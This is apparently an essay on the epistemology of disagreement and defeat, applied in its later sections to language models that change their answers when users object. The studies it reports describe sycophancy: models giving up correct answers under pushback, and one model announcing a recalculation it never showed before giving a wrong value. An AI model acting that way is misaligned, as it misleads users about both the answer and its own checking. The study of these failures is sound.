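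Suppose, though, that the man is the greatest living authority on the period, and that he objects to 90 per cent of wrong interpretations and only 1 per cent of correct ones. If the historian is usually right nine times in ten, she is right about 9 per cent of the time when he objects. If his actual rates determine whether his objection defeats her belief, then it does, even though nobody in the hall could tell him from a crank.

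Grundmann and Richard Fumerton would both deny this, for different reasons. Grundmann defines peers on a question as people who are equally reliable about it, so in that respect his treatment is a reliabilist one. What does the defeating, however, is the hearer's belief that she faces a peer. His argument is roughly this:

1. Paula is prima facie justified in believing that her share is $43.
2. She believes that Paul, who disagrees, is her peer in arithmetic.
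3. Peers are about equally reliable.
4. So what she believes about Paul counts as strongly against her answer as her own calculation counts for it.
5. So her belief is no longer justified.

The historian has no such belief about the stranger, and so has no defeater.

Fumerton is an internalist who holds that a person's justified beliefs must rest on evidence to which she has privileged access. In *You Can't Trust a Philosopher* (2010), he imagines that he adds up a column of figures, checks it and gets 5,432, while somebody equally careful gets 5,433. He says the other result is as significant as if he had redone the addition himself and got a different total. But this holds only if he has good reason to believe that the other person is at least as reliable as he is. He has such a reason for simple arithmetic, since most educated people add at least as well as he does. The historian has no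 comparable information about the stranger.

Grundmann and Fumerton disagree about a diner who believes, on no grounds, that the man at the next table is as good at arithmetic as she is, and hears him call out $45. Grundmann holds that her own belief about the bill is defeated, because even an unjustified belief that someone is a peer can be a defeater. Fumerton denies this. Fumerton's view is better, since, as Graham and Lyons argued about groundless doubts, it would be odd to drop a well-founded belief because of an unfounded one. Grundmann does allow that she can escape the defeater by correcting her opinion of the man, so only a well-grounded belief about peerhood would force her to suspend judgment.

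Both would say that Paula has a defeater if the calculator checks gave her excellent grounds for trusting Paul, even if his record was luck and he is bad at arithmetic. A reliabilist who looks only at Paul's own rates would say that she has none, because Paul disagrees with her whether she is right or wrong. But a reliabilist who looks at everyone with a record like Paul's would say that she has one, because most such people are good at arithmetic. Similarly, a reliabilist can look at strangers who voice unexplained doubts after talks. Their rates are probably close to the grumbler's, which would leave the historian's belief justified until somebody tells her who the man is. So for a reliabilist, the actual rates determine whether there is a defeater once she has decided which objections count as similar, and deciding that is the generality problem again.

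Grundmann also argues that Paul's disagreement is a rebutting defeater, not an undercutting one. It shows that Paul or Paula made a mistake, but not that Paula calculated badly or in bad conditions, since two reliable people will sometimes disagree. He compares the case to a stick that looks bent but feels straight. The feel of the stick is a rebutting defeater because it is a reason to think that the stick isn't bent. One could also say that eyesight is right at most half the time when it conflicts with an equally trustworthy sense of touch. But if that made the defeater undercutting, rebutting defeaters in general would be undercutting too.

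He adds that the reliability of a process depends only on conditions that help to cause the belief, and the disagreement came after both answers. So on his view, Paula's arithmetic is as reliable after Paul speaks as it was before, and 0.47 is the probability of her answer given all the evidence she now has. *Reliabilism and Defeat* allows 0.47 to count as a kind of reliability, because its global standard compares beliefs held in similar states of mind, whatever caused them. A reliabilist who follows Grundmann on this point still needs a separate no-defeater condition.

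### How to find out whether someone is a peer

Grundmann considers four grounds for taking an opponent to be a peer and thinks that only a track record is sufficient. He uses the historian's heckler to argue against treating strangers as peers by default. Shared opinions are not enough, because people who agree on most questions can still differ widely in reliability. He imagines two philosophers who agree on 70 per cent of the questions in their field and are right about 60 per cent of those, or 42 per cent of all the questions. The first is also right every time they disagree, so she is right about 72 per cent of the questions overall, compared with her colleague's 42 per cent. General ability is not enough either, since almost nobody accepts Berkeley's view of the nature of reality, though almost everyone thinks he was a brilliant philosopher.

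Philosophers have nothing like a calculator to settle their disputes, so Grundmann concludes that they have no good grounds for regarding one another as peers and may keep their views. Fumerton goes further and argues that most philosophers are unreliable, because they give so many incompatible answers to each question that most of the answers must be false. He concludes that he needn't worry when they disagree with him, and he calls the evidence of their unreliability a defeater for the potential defeater. But Fumerton is also a philosopher, so the same evidence suggests that he is unreliable.

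The formula shows that if an objector is equally likely to object to right and wrong answers, an objection leaves accuracy unchanged at *a*. Paula's arithmetic therefore remains reliable, but a philosopher whose answers were right only a third of the time before anyone objected is still right only a third of the time.

### Does she need a reason to dismiss the objection?

Fumerton's manoeuvre suggests a general argument that anyone who keeps a belief in the face of disagreement must have something to set against it:

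1. Another person's disagreement defeats a belief unless the believer has a defeater-defeater.
2. The only possible defeater-defeater is that her process is more reliable than the objector's.
3. She can't check whether it is.
4. So she isn't justified in keeping her belief.

Suppose an expert bird-watcher, whose quick identifications are nearly always right, takes a bird in the reeds to be a sedge warbler, and the beginner beside her disagrees. She has never kept track of how often either of them is right, so the argument would count against her belief.

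Step 2 is too strong. In Fumerton's example, he believes that a department meeting is on Friday, while his colleague Diane believes it is on Thursday. He knows that somebody misinformed her as a practical joke. That knowledge is a good defeater-defeater, even if she is at least as reliable as he is. But the expert has no such explanation for the beginner's disagreement.

A reliabilist can also deny that step 4 follows from step 3. The expert's belief that she is the better judge has to be justified, but for a reliabilist this requires only that it come from a reliable process, not that she has checked it. If experienced bird-watchers can usually tell who is a novice, her belief that he is one is justified, even if she could not defend it.

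Elga's argument seems to block this reply. Two friends who think they are equally good at judging horse races watch a long series of them without learning the results. Suppose one friend is entitled to be 70 per cent confident that she is right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, she will expect to have been right in about seventy and will conclude that she is the better judge. Elga finds it absurd that she could learn this just by comparing her opinions with her friend's, even if she is the better judge. He points out that his argument has the same form as the familiar objection that reliabilism would let a person learn that her colour vision is reliable simply by looking at walls and noting that each is the colour it appears to be.

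A reliabilist can agree that the friend's conclusion is unjustified. Anyone who scores disagreements this way will conclude that she is the better judge. If both friends do it, at least one of them is wrong, so the method is right at most half the time. But the reliabilist's position is harder to defend if each verdict about a race is still justified after the disagreement. The friend could then validly infer from her justified beliefs about who won that her companion made the mistakes, and Goldman's clause about conditionally reliable processes would justify that conclusion. To block this inference, the reliabilist has to accept that each disagreement between peers defeats the belief about that race.

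Disagreements alone can sometimes show who is less reliable, provided one party starts with an advantage. Christensen imagines that 99 per cent of almanacs are 98 per cent accurate, and the other 1 per cent, from a careless publisher, are 1 per cent accurate. An almanac's owner has excellent reason to believe hers is a good one, but knows nothing about a stranger's. If the two almanacs disagree about one yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, she should be about 60 per cent confident in her own almanac's answer. If they disagree about seventeen questions in a row, one of them is almost certainly from the careless publisher, and she is sure it isn't hers. Her confidence in the first disputed answer should then rise above 99 per cent, higher than it was before the disagreements.

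The more basic reply is to reject step 1. Suppose the beginner disputes the expert's correct identifications as often as her mistaken ones. Then his objection provides no information about the bird. Her identification is as likely to be correct after the objection as before, so she has no defeater to answer. The argument assumes that every objection is a defeater until the believer answers it.

Christensen defends revising one's beliefs when peers disagree, but he has his own reason to reject step 1. He contrasts two principles. The demanding one requires a person to revise her belief unless she has good independent reason to think she is better placed than the objector. The milder one requires her to revise only so far as she has good independent reason to think the objector is as well placed as she is. Christensen rejects the demanding principle because of a case in which a man in an aluminium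 foil hat says that almost everyone is deluded except people with foil hats. The man disputes so many of her beliefs that she has almost nothing left with which to show independently that she is the saner of the two, so the demanding principle would make her give up most of what she believes. The milder one wouldn't, because she has no good reason to trust him either.

So the argument does not hold in every case, but it does hold for the diners. Paula has excellent evidence that Paul is as good as she is, so his answer counts against hers and she needs something to counter it. The expert has no such evidence about the beginner.

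### Good and bad objections that look alike

An internalist will say that this reply helps only people who can recognise uninformative objections. Suppose the expert meets two strangers on the path, and each tells her in the same confident tone that she has misidentified a bird. The first has the critic's rates from the table and the second has the grumbler's. If only each stranger's own rates matter, her accuracy is 0.53 when the first objects and 0.88 when the second does. If justification requires an accuracy of at least 0.7, her belief would be unjustified in the first case and justified in the second, though the two cases seem the same to her.

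A reliabilist can avoid that result by counting together all the objections that the believer can't tell apart. If she is equally likely to meet either man, the table's first two rows add up to 225 correct answers and 64 wrong ones, which gives an accuracy of 0.78 for both encounters. There is a good reason to count this way: she can respond only to what she can detect, so she can't adopt a way of responding that keeps the belief against the grumbler and drops it against the critic. *r* and *w* therefore measure how well a way of responding works only if they cover every objection to which she would respond in that way.

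This partly satisfies the internalist, because objections that seem the same have the same effect. But it doesn't require access, since the expert may have no idea that the figure is 0.78. The effect of a remark also still depends on the surroundings, as with the red vase in the honest and dishonest towns. If most strangers on one path are critics and most on another are grumblers, the same remark can defeat a belief on the first path but not on the second, which an internalist will reject.

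The internalist has to say what the expert should do when she can't tell how often such strangers are right. Suspending judgment whenever anyone objects would be as damaging as the principle Christensen rejects. Fumerton and Christensen instead require positive reason to trust the objector before his disagreement defeats a belief. This protects a believer who knows nothing about the objector, but it protects a believer with poor eyesight as well as it protects the expert, provided neither has reason to doubt herself. The reliabilist can distinguish the two because the expert was more accurate before anyone objected.

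### Judging the objector without the disputed reasoning

The word "independent" in Christensen's principles comes from a further requirement that he calls Independence. In deciding how far to trust someone's opinion on a question, and so whether to change one's own, one shouldn't use the reasoning behind one's own opinion. Christensen introduces this requirement to rule out reasoning such as Paula's would be if she said, "The answer is $43, so Paul is wrong, so I needn't worry that he disagrees." Someone who reasoned like this could dismiss any number of experts.

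The diner who checked with a calculator can trust herself without violating Independence. She used an extremely reliable method and knows that she is sincere and clear-headed. Christensen points out that she could have given this reason before seeing the bill. Her reason depends on facts about how she reasoned, but not on the calculation itself.

Many philosophers reject the demand or the conclusions others draw from it. *More hope for conciliationism* (2025) reports that the view that peers who disagree should move toward each other's views has been received mostly negatively, partly because critics such as Lord (*From Independence to Conciliationism*, 2014) accuse it of relying on false principles. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers new counterexamples to Christensen's wording and defends a revised version.

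The alternative that looks most attractive to an externalist is what Elga calls the right-reasons view, which he finds in Thomas Kelly's work. In one of Kelly's cases, two peers share evidence that makes a claim 20 per cent likely. One judges this correctly and the other puts it at 80. The equal weight view seems to tell both to move to 50. Kelly thinks it implausible that both should move equally far when one of them had judged the evidence correctly. Christensen replies that the original evidence also gives the mistaken peer a reason to move, so the mistaken peer's belief at 50 is still less rational than the other's. But Christensen thinks the peer who judged correctly should move to 50 as well, because the other's opinion gives her a check on her reasoning that her own opinion can't provide.

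A reliabilist might side with Kelly, arguing that someone who has reasoned correctly has used a better process than someone who hasn't. But "reasoning correctly" describes a process by its success. If process types could be defined this way, every diner who got the sum right would count as perfectly reliable, and no disagreement could defeat her belief. Conee and Feldman made the same objection to calling each winning horse a horse of the suitable type. If Paula's and Paul's processes are both described as mental arithmetic, they are equally reliable, whichever of them is right tonight.

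The reliabilist therefore has her own reason to object to the dismissal that Independence rules out. If Paula reasons "My answer is right, so he is wrong," she will conclude that Paul is wrong whether or not her own answer is right. If she handles every dispute with him this way, the answers she keeps will be correct about 47 per cent of the time.

But she needn't accept Independence without exceptions, because using the disputed reasoning is sometimes a good way to decide which objections to take seriously. Fumerton's example is the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins two times in three, because the first choice is wrong two times in three. Fumerton was once certain that switching made no difference,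 and so are most people he explains the puzzle to. He dismisses their disagreement because he remembers making the same mistake and expects them to agree once he has led them through the reasoning.

Some of that does not depend on reasoning about the puzzle. If people who work through it nearly always change their minds in the same direction, this is evidence that they were wrong before. But when somebody objects that two closed doors must be equally likely, Fumerton has to use his own reasoning about the puzzle to find the error. On a strict reading of Independence, he may not use that reasoning to discount the objection. A reliabilist can allow it if people who find a specific error in an objection are usually right about the error. They are not usually right in subjects where everyone finds errors in everyone else's arguments, as perhaps in philosophy, so finding an error there does not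 justify ignoring a peer.

Paula might do the sum again, but it is unclear whether Independence allows her to use the result. Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, notes that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean either that particular piece of reasoning or any reasoning of the same type. The new calculation is fresh evidence on the narrower reading but is excluded on the broader one.

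For a reliabilist, whether a second calculation helps Paula depends on whether her mistakes tend to recur. Suppose that $43 and $45 are the only possible answers, and that her second attempt is independent of her first. If she gets $43 again, it is nine times as likely to be right as $45, so its probability returns to 90 per cent. But if she got $43 because she misread the total on the bill, she will probably get it every time.

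## How accurate are language models after a user objects, and can they tell which objections are right?

Paula knew from a long record how often Paul's sums were right. A language model usually has no such record for a stranger who objects to its answer, but researchers can compile one for users in general by counting how often they object to right and wrong answers. Researchers can also measure how often a model gives up a right answer after an objection (its flip rate) and how often it replaces a wrong answer with the right one (its recovery rate).

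### How often do users object to correct answers?

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, used WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots, from April 2023 to July 2025. Huang selected replies in which the assistant clearly disputed or endorsed a claim by the user, then checked whether the user's next message pushed back. Pushback included doubting or rejecting the reply and insisting on one's own view. One language model identified the pushback, and a language model also judged whether the assistant's position was correct.

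Among users who replied, 20.5 per cent pushed back when the assistant had disputed their claim, and 8.2 per cent did when it had endorsed the claim. Whether the assistant was right had less effect on how often they pushed back. The table uses the two rates of pushback as *r* and *w* in the formula for accuracy given an objection. Its last column assumes, for illustration, that 90 per cent of the assistant's positions are correct.

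| Who pushes back | On correct positions | On incorrect positions | Ratio | Accuracy given an objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real users whose claim the assistant disputed | 19.3% | 23.8% | 1.2 | 0.88 |
| Real users whose claim the assistant endorsed | 7.2% | 12.2% | 1.7 | 0.84 |
| Simulated users whose claim the assistant disputed | 21.1% | 48.8% | 2.3 | 0.80 |
| Simulated users whose claim the assistant endorsed | 16.2% | 58.1% | 3.6 | 0.72 |

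Real users are therefore much like the grumbler. Their ratios are well below the figure of about 3.9 that would bring an assistant from 90 per cent accuracy to below 70. Even at the ends of Huang's 95 per cent intervals that make users look most discerning, the ratio after an endorsement is only 3.1. But if only 60 per cent of the assistant's positions were correct, the first two rows would give 0.55 and 0.47.

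These figures are rough. Huang did not plan the split by correctness in advance, and the two language models that judged correctness agreed only moderately. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged about 150 of the disputes, real users pushed back on 13.8 per cent of correct positions and 26.6 per cent of incorrect ones, which gives a ratio of 1.9 and an accuracy of 0.82. The model used to detect pushback found only about 45 per cent of the disagreements in another dataset, though this wouldn't affect the ratio if it missed the same share of objections to correct and incorrect positions. Huang studied only replies about the user's own claims, so the rates may differ for someone who asks a factual question and then doubts the answer.

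The simulated users in the table are instances of another language model, GPT-6 Luna, which Huang told to write the user's next message. Many tests of chatbots use simulated users like these. Huang's simulated users often disputed the claim they were supposed to hold, because it was wrong. In a test with such users, a model receives objections that deserve more attention than those of real users.

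People can catch a chatbot's mistakes when they have a reason to get the answer right. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) paid participants a small bonus for each exam question they answered correctly with a chatbot's help. Participants sometimes chose the right answer even though the chatbot never gave it, and did so more often with Llama 3.1 8B than with the stronger GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and better models make fewer mistakes for users to catch, though those mistakes may be subtler.

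### What does a model gain by changing its answer?

Suppose a model gets a fraction *a* of its answers right and somebody objects to every answer. If its flip rate is *k* and its recovery rate is *c*, then:

> accuracy after the objection = *a*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

A model that ignored every objection would keep its original accuracy, *a*. Changing answers raises accuracy only if the model corrects more answers than it spoils, which happens when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). *Room to Reconsider* (2026) calls this threshold the break-even accuracy.

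Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, tested two very small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Each model answered trivia questions, received one of four scripted objections, and answered again. The user either only expressed doubt, claimed to be an expert, was upset, or reported that everyone else disagreed. Qwen replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 41.8 per cent of cases and Llama in 43.1 per cent. Qwen corrected only 12.5 per cent of its wrong answers and Llama only 14 per cent.

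Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time, with a flip rate of 42 per cent and a recovery rate of 12.5 per cent. After objections, the correct answers it keeps make up 40.6 per cent of all its answers (0.7 × 0.58), and the wrong answers it corrects add 3.8 per cent (0.3 × 0.125), so its accuracy falls to about 44 per cent. Its break-even accuracy, at which objections would cause as many losses as gains, is 23 per cent. Llama also withdrew 8.2 per cent of its correct answers without settling on another. If those count as losses, a 70 per cent accurate model with Llama's rates would end at about 38 per cent.

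The recovery rates are uncertain because they come from only 34 questions per model. Aamir and Bin Adil selected mostly questions the model could answer and kept a few it couldn't. Part of the gap between flips and recoveries is unavoidable, since a trivia question has many wrong answers and only one right one. The size of the effect also depends on how the objection is worded, and this varies by model. Qwen gave way most often when the user simply expressed doubt (49.7 per cent), and Llama when the user was upset (52.4 per cent).

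In an experiment like this, the same objection follows right and wrong answers, so it carries no information about which are right. The model can benefit only if the objection prompts a better second attempt. Real objections are slightly more informative, but they don't make changing answers much safer. If 88 per cent of the answers that draw an objection are correct, as in the first row of the table, a model gains by reconsidering only if its recovery rate is more than seven times its flip rate.

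A model may do better on a second attempt if it has room to make one. *Room to Reconsider* argues that reply length determines whether pushback makes a model sycophantic (deferring to the user at the expense of accuracy) or self-correcting. With full-length replies, the paper estimated a loss in only one setting, OLMo-2 7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The model's first answers there were 76.6 per cent accurate, and its break-even accuracy was 74.2 per cent. The estimated loss was 1.2 points, with an interval from a loss of 4.8 to a gain of 2.4, so there may have been no loss.

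Larger models can still do badly. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 1,000 questions about biomedical research, each with the answer yes, no or maybe. Another model then objected four times, starting with mild confusion and ending with open scepticism about the AI. By the end, GPT-5 had given up 88.4 per cent of its correct answers and 68.4 per cent of its incorrect ones. For every 1,000 questions, it kept about 82 of its 709 correct answers and about 92 of its 291 incorrect ones, so only 47 per cent of the answers it kept were right, compared with 71 per cent of its first answers.

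If GPT-5 could tell good objections from bad ones, the answers it kept should have been more accurate than its original answers, but they were not. Of the ten models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely to give up wrong answers than right ones. An estimated 62 per cent of the answers it kept were right, compared with 53 per cent of its original answers. But it gave up most of its right answers as well as most of its wrong ones, and giving up a wrong answer does not correct it if the new answer is also wrong, as when a model changes a wrong "yes" to a wrong "maybe".

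The kind of question also mattered. When Kim and colleagues asked for a diagnosis in an open-ended case, GPT-5 kept 83 per cent of its first answers through all four objections, while Claude Haiku 4.5 kept fewer than 5 per cent.

### Can models resist a bad argument?

Unlike a bare objection, an argument gives a model something to assess, and it can contain an error that the model might find. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to arguments for wrong answers, using 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects. They instructed a model to write an argument for a wrong option. In a new session, they asked a model the question, and if it answered correctly, they showed it the argument and asked again. They told the model only that the reasoning supported another choice, and no user expressed doubt or displeasure.

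The seven models differed widely in how many of their correct answers they gave up. Llama 3.1 8B gave up 97.3 per cent, GPT-5.1 23.4 per cent and Qwen3.5 35B 17.5 per cent. Within the Qwen family, larger models gave up a smaller share, but Llama 3.3 70B gave up 75.8 per cent, far more than the much smaller Qwen3.5 9B. When the researchers showed models each other's arguments, which model was being challenged explained 77 per cent of the variation in flip rates, and which model wrote the argument explained 12 per cent.

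On average, a ten-sentence argument was barely more effective than a one-sentence argument. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session had a larger effect, raising every model's flip rate, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 points for Qwen3.5 4B. That information is irrelevant to whether the argument is sound. It might even have been a reason for caution, because the model had just given a different answer to the same question.

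Flip rates ranged from 20.9 per cent in elementary mathematics to 80.8 per cent in moral disputes. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that it is harder to argue plausibly for a wrong answer when a question has one verifiable answer. Working through the question can expose the mistake in the argument, as it does in the Monty Hall puzzle. An argument in a moral dispute may contain no identifiable mistake, and the official answer may be less certain.

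All the arguments in this experiment were for wrong answers, so a model that ignored every argument would have scored perfectly. Nikeghbal and colleagues measured flip rates but not recovery rates, so GPT-5.1's relative steadiness could come from finding the errors or from a general reluctance to change its answers. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes, in which a model writes out its working at length before it answers. Replies in which models kept their answers were longer, at about 1,800 characters compared with 1,150, which is consistent with the idea that working through an argument helps.

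### Recalculating and giving way

To tell whether a model corrected a mistake or just gave in, we need to know whether its first answer was right and what it would have done if nobody had objected. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed each conversation with the user's objection and again with the objection deleted. They did this about 760,000 times with eleven large models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

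Huang and Zhang compared objections that assert the opposite answer with objections that only challenge the one given. On 240 short moral cases, which the models had to call wrong or acceptable, a model's response to one kind of objection barely predicted its response to the other. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini switched 38 percentage points more often than with no objection, but mild doubt raised its rate by only about 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opposite opinion raised the rate by 13 points and mild doubt by 22. Neither kind of objection had much effect on Opus 5, even on cases where its answers varied from one attempt to the next. Huang and Zhang don't treat these cases as having a known correct answer, so Opus 5's steadiness can't be scored as accuracy.

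They also gave six of the models arithmetic problems with a definite answer. In each problem, a simple program updates two counters for a number of rounds, and the model has to say whether one of them ends above a given value. Because there are only two possible answers, a model that gives up a wrong answer always adopts the right one.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to give up wrong answers than right ones, by 51 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion and by 65 when the user expressed mild doubt. It did this by redoing the calculation. When the user did not object, 15 per cent of its second replies showed numerical working, compared with 70 to 91 per cent under four of the six politely worded objections. Of the replies with working, 85 to 94 per cent ended with the right answer.

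Haiku 4.5 was more likely to give up right answers than wrong ones, and the gap was 16.5 percentage points when the user stated an opinion. After that objection, it switched sides in 98 per cent of the replies that showed no working. In one conversation, it had correctly followed the program through 54 rounds. After the user disagreed, it announced a recalculation but showed none, and gave a new, wrong value.

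Sonnet 4.6 succeeded without assessing the user. The objection was the same whether its answer was right or wrong, so it couldn't use the objection to decide which answers to change. It checked its answer and kept or changed it based on the result. As with Paula's second attempt at her sum, this works only if the first mistake doesn't recur. A count of changed answers alone would not distinguish Sonnet 4.6, whose changes were often corrections, from Haiku 4.5, which changed its answer regardless of what it was.

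Written working can also make a model more likely to keep a wrong answer. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's first answer on 21 problems with their own derivations. When the derivation was correct, objections increased how often the model gave up the answer by 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 17 to 32 points when the conversation contained only the value and the verdict. But when they introduced an error into one round of the derivation, the model was also more likely to keep the resulting wrong answer. Under the two challenges that asserted nothing, it still corrected the flawed derivation 57 and 38 per cent of the time, and abandoned the correct one 6 and 4 per cent of the time. On a fresh set of problems, it was unclear whether correct derivations made the model less likely to give up its answer.

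### Does correct feedback reveal errors that a model misses?

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) provides evidence that objections can do more than prompt a model to recheck its answer, so even a model that rechecks unprompted could gain from them. The researchers started with 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and answers from OpenAI's o3 model. A second model damaged each answer in four ways, for instance by reversing a condition in code, swapping one name for another, or deleting a vital detail. The researchers then asked Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B to improve the damaged answers, with and without feedback.

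Gemini repaired 86.3 per cent of the damage without help, 89.7 per cent when told only that something was wrong, 92.8 per cent when told what the problem was, and 95.6 per cent when told how to fix it. Qwen repaired 42.7 per cent without help and 77.9 per cent when told how to fix the problem. So correct feedback that included the solution removed about two thirds of the errors that Gemini had missed and about three fifths of those that Qwen had missed.

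Every answer in this experiment contained an error and all the feedback was correct, so the results measure the recovery rate but not the flip rate. A user who sent the bare remark after every answer would get the same small improvement on the wrong answers, but would also risk changing the right ones. The difference between 89.7 and 95.6 per cent suggests that much of an objection's value is in its content, which a model can check, as Sonnet 4.6 checked its sums.

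Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used real feedback from users, which raised the share of resolved issues from 70 to 89 per cent for Gemini and from 26 to 53 per cent for Qwen. This is weaker evidence, because "resolved" meant only that the new answer did what the user had asked. A model that adopted a user's mistaken correction could count as resolving the issue. Human annotators also agreed with the automatic judge much less often on these cases than on the artificial ones.

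Models are also not very good at recognising a successful correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took artificially damaged answers that Gemini had repaired only with feedback, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare each repaired answer with the unrepaired one. It preferred the repaired answer in just 54.6 per cent of cases. A model's judgement is also worse on the problems where it most needs correction from others. When Gemini 3 Flash compared repaired and unrepaired answers written by Qwen, it chose the repaired one 87.7 per cent of the time for problems it could fix by itself, and 72.2 per cent of the time for problems it could fix only with feedback.

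### Does a model's confidence separate its right answers from its wrong ones?

The wording of a reply is a poor guide to whether the model has changed its answer. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, collected 32,340 replies from 14 models to simulated disagreement. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, but 59 per cent of those left the original claim unchanged. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in only 0.8 per cent of replies, while an older DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters did so in 40 per cent. Alnasser and colleagues did not score the claims for correctness, so GPT-5.2 could have been rejecting bad objections or keeping its claims regardless of whether the objections were right.

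Researchers can measure confidence more directly by asking a model how sure it is, looking up the probability it gave to its own answer, or training a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal activations. They often score these measures by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

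*Not One Belief* (2026) compared these measures before and after a user tried to persuade the model:

| Measure of confidence | AUROC before | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the model says about its confidence | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Probability of its own answer | about 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.85 | 0.65 |

Before the user tried to persuade the model, the probability and the probe separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but the model's stated confidence was almost useless for this. After persuasion, stated confidence improved and did better than the other two, though it was still about 0.3 below the model's actual accuracy. According to *Not One Belief*, the probe got worse because it now tracked which answer the model would keep, whether or not that answer was true.

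The best measures therefore lose much of their value after a user objects, which is when they would be most useful. One remedy would be to record the model's confidence before anyone objects. *Room to Reconsider* found that this earlier confidence partly predicts which correct answers a model will give up. For Qwen3-4B, its AUROC was 0.75 when the second reply had to be short and 0.80 when it could be long. Adding a probe raised these figures to 0.80 and 0.84. In the two very small models, Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a single direction in the internal activations that would show whether the model was about to give in. The AUROC was as high as 0.81 on the examples used to find the direction, but on held-out questions it was only 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama.

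A model can reasonably give up uncertain answers more readily than confident ones, but uncertainty doesn't explain every changed answer. Even when it could write a full reply, Qwen3-4B gave up 11.3 per cent of the correct answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90 per cent, and OLMo-2 7B gave up 12.8 per cent.

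## Does a user's objection defeat an answer whose reliability the model cannot check?

Flip rates and recovery rates measure what models do after an objection. Whether a model should have kept its answer is a question about justification. Philosophers developed their accounts of justification for people, who have beliefs, and it isn't obvious that language models have beliefs too.

### Is there anything for an objection to defeat?

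Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's answers mean nothing, because all linguistic meaning depends on speakers' intentions and other attitudes, and language models lack the attitudes required. If a woman says that a bat is stuck in the window, for example, her intention settles whether "bat" refers to an animal or a piece of sports equipment. On this view, a model's output is like an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. Readers supply a meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and they can still gain knowledge that way.

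If this is right, a user who objects to an answer contradicts only his own reading of it. But the user does have beliefs, so the question becomes whether those are defeated. Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask whether mistaking the outputs for assertions defeats people's justification for relying on them, but they don't answer. A reliabilist can say that it usually doesn't, since thermometers assert nothing either and nobody distrusts them for that reason. A greater risk to the user is a model that changes its output to agree with him whether or not he is right. Because such a model would agree either way, its agreement is no evidence for his view.

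Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, accept that a model's text has meaning but deny that the model makes any judgment in producing it. They describe text generation as a random walk through likely continuations, and hold that nothing inside the model distinguishes true continuations from false ones. The model, they argue, has forced confidence in place of metacognition, the human ability to monitor one's own thinking. They use the term Epistemia for the resulting condition, in which fluent text substitutes for evaluating a claim.

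The claim about true and false continuations looks too strong. *Not One Belief* found that, before a user applies pressure, the probability a model gives to its own answer separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Even if the claim were correct, it would not settle the matter for a reliabilist, because Goldman's theory requires a process to yield mostly truths but doesn't require anything in the process to mark them as truths. The theory does require a belief, however, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models form none.

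One way around this is to assess a model's answers without attributing beliefs to it. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, denies that models have beliefs but treats their outputs as functioning like claims to knowledge, so one can ask whether the firmness of a claim matches the support behind it. Similarly, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, cite Goldman in saying that an AI system needn't understand truth to yield justified outputs, provided that it reliably tracks truth. But Goldman's theory also includes a condition for defeat. If reliable outputs can be justified without belief, something should also be able to defeat that justification, so the functional view needs an account of defeat as much as the original theory did.

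Another way is to look for beliefs inside the model. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used probes on 12 models to sort statements into those a model believes, disbelieves or suspends judgment on. They then measured each belief's stability, or how often it stays above the model's threshold for belief when one conditions on another statement that the model doesn't reject. A model might strongly support "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which would make the first belief fragile.

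The researchers compared beliefs to which a model gave equal probability, then challenged the model repeatedly in conversation. The less stable beliefs moved more in 83.3 per cent of the combinations of model and subject. So these models have something that resembles a belief and predicts how they respond to objections. But stability is only resistance to change, and a model can firmly hold a false belief. The probes also learned from statements labelled true or false, so they may partly detect what is true as well as what the model is disposed to rely on.

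A reliabilist can use either the functional view or the probes. The functional view assumes less, and it lets us apply the accounts of defeat to answers by replacing "continuing to believe" with "keeping an answer".

### Rechecking an answer without knowing one's own reliability

Suppose a user asks how old the mathematician Ada Lovelace was when she died, and a model correctly answers 36. She was born on 10 December 1815 and died on 27 November 1852, thirteen days before her 37th birthday. The model gets 95 per cent of such questions right, but it has no record of its past answers and cannot find out how often it is right about them.

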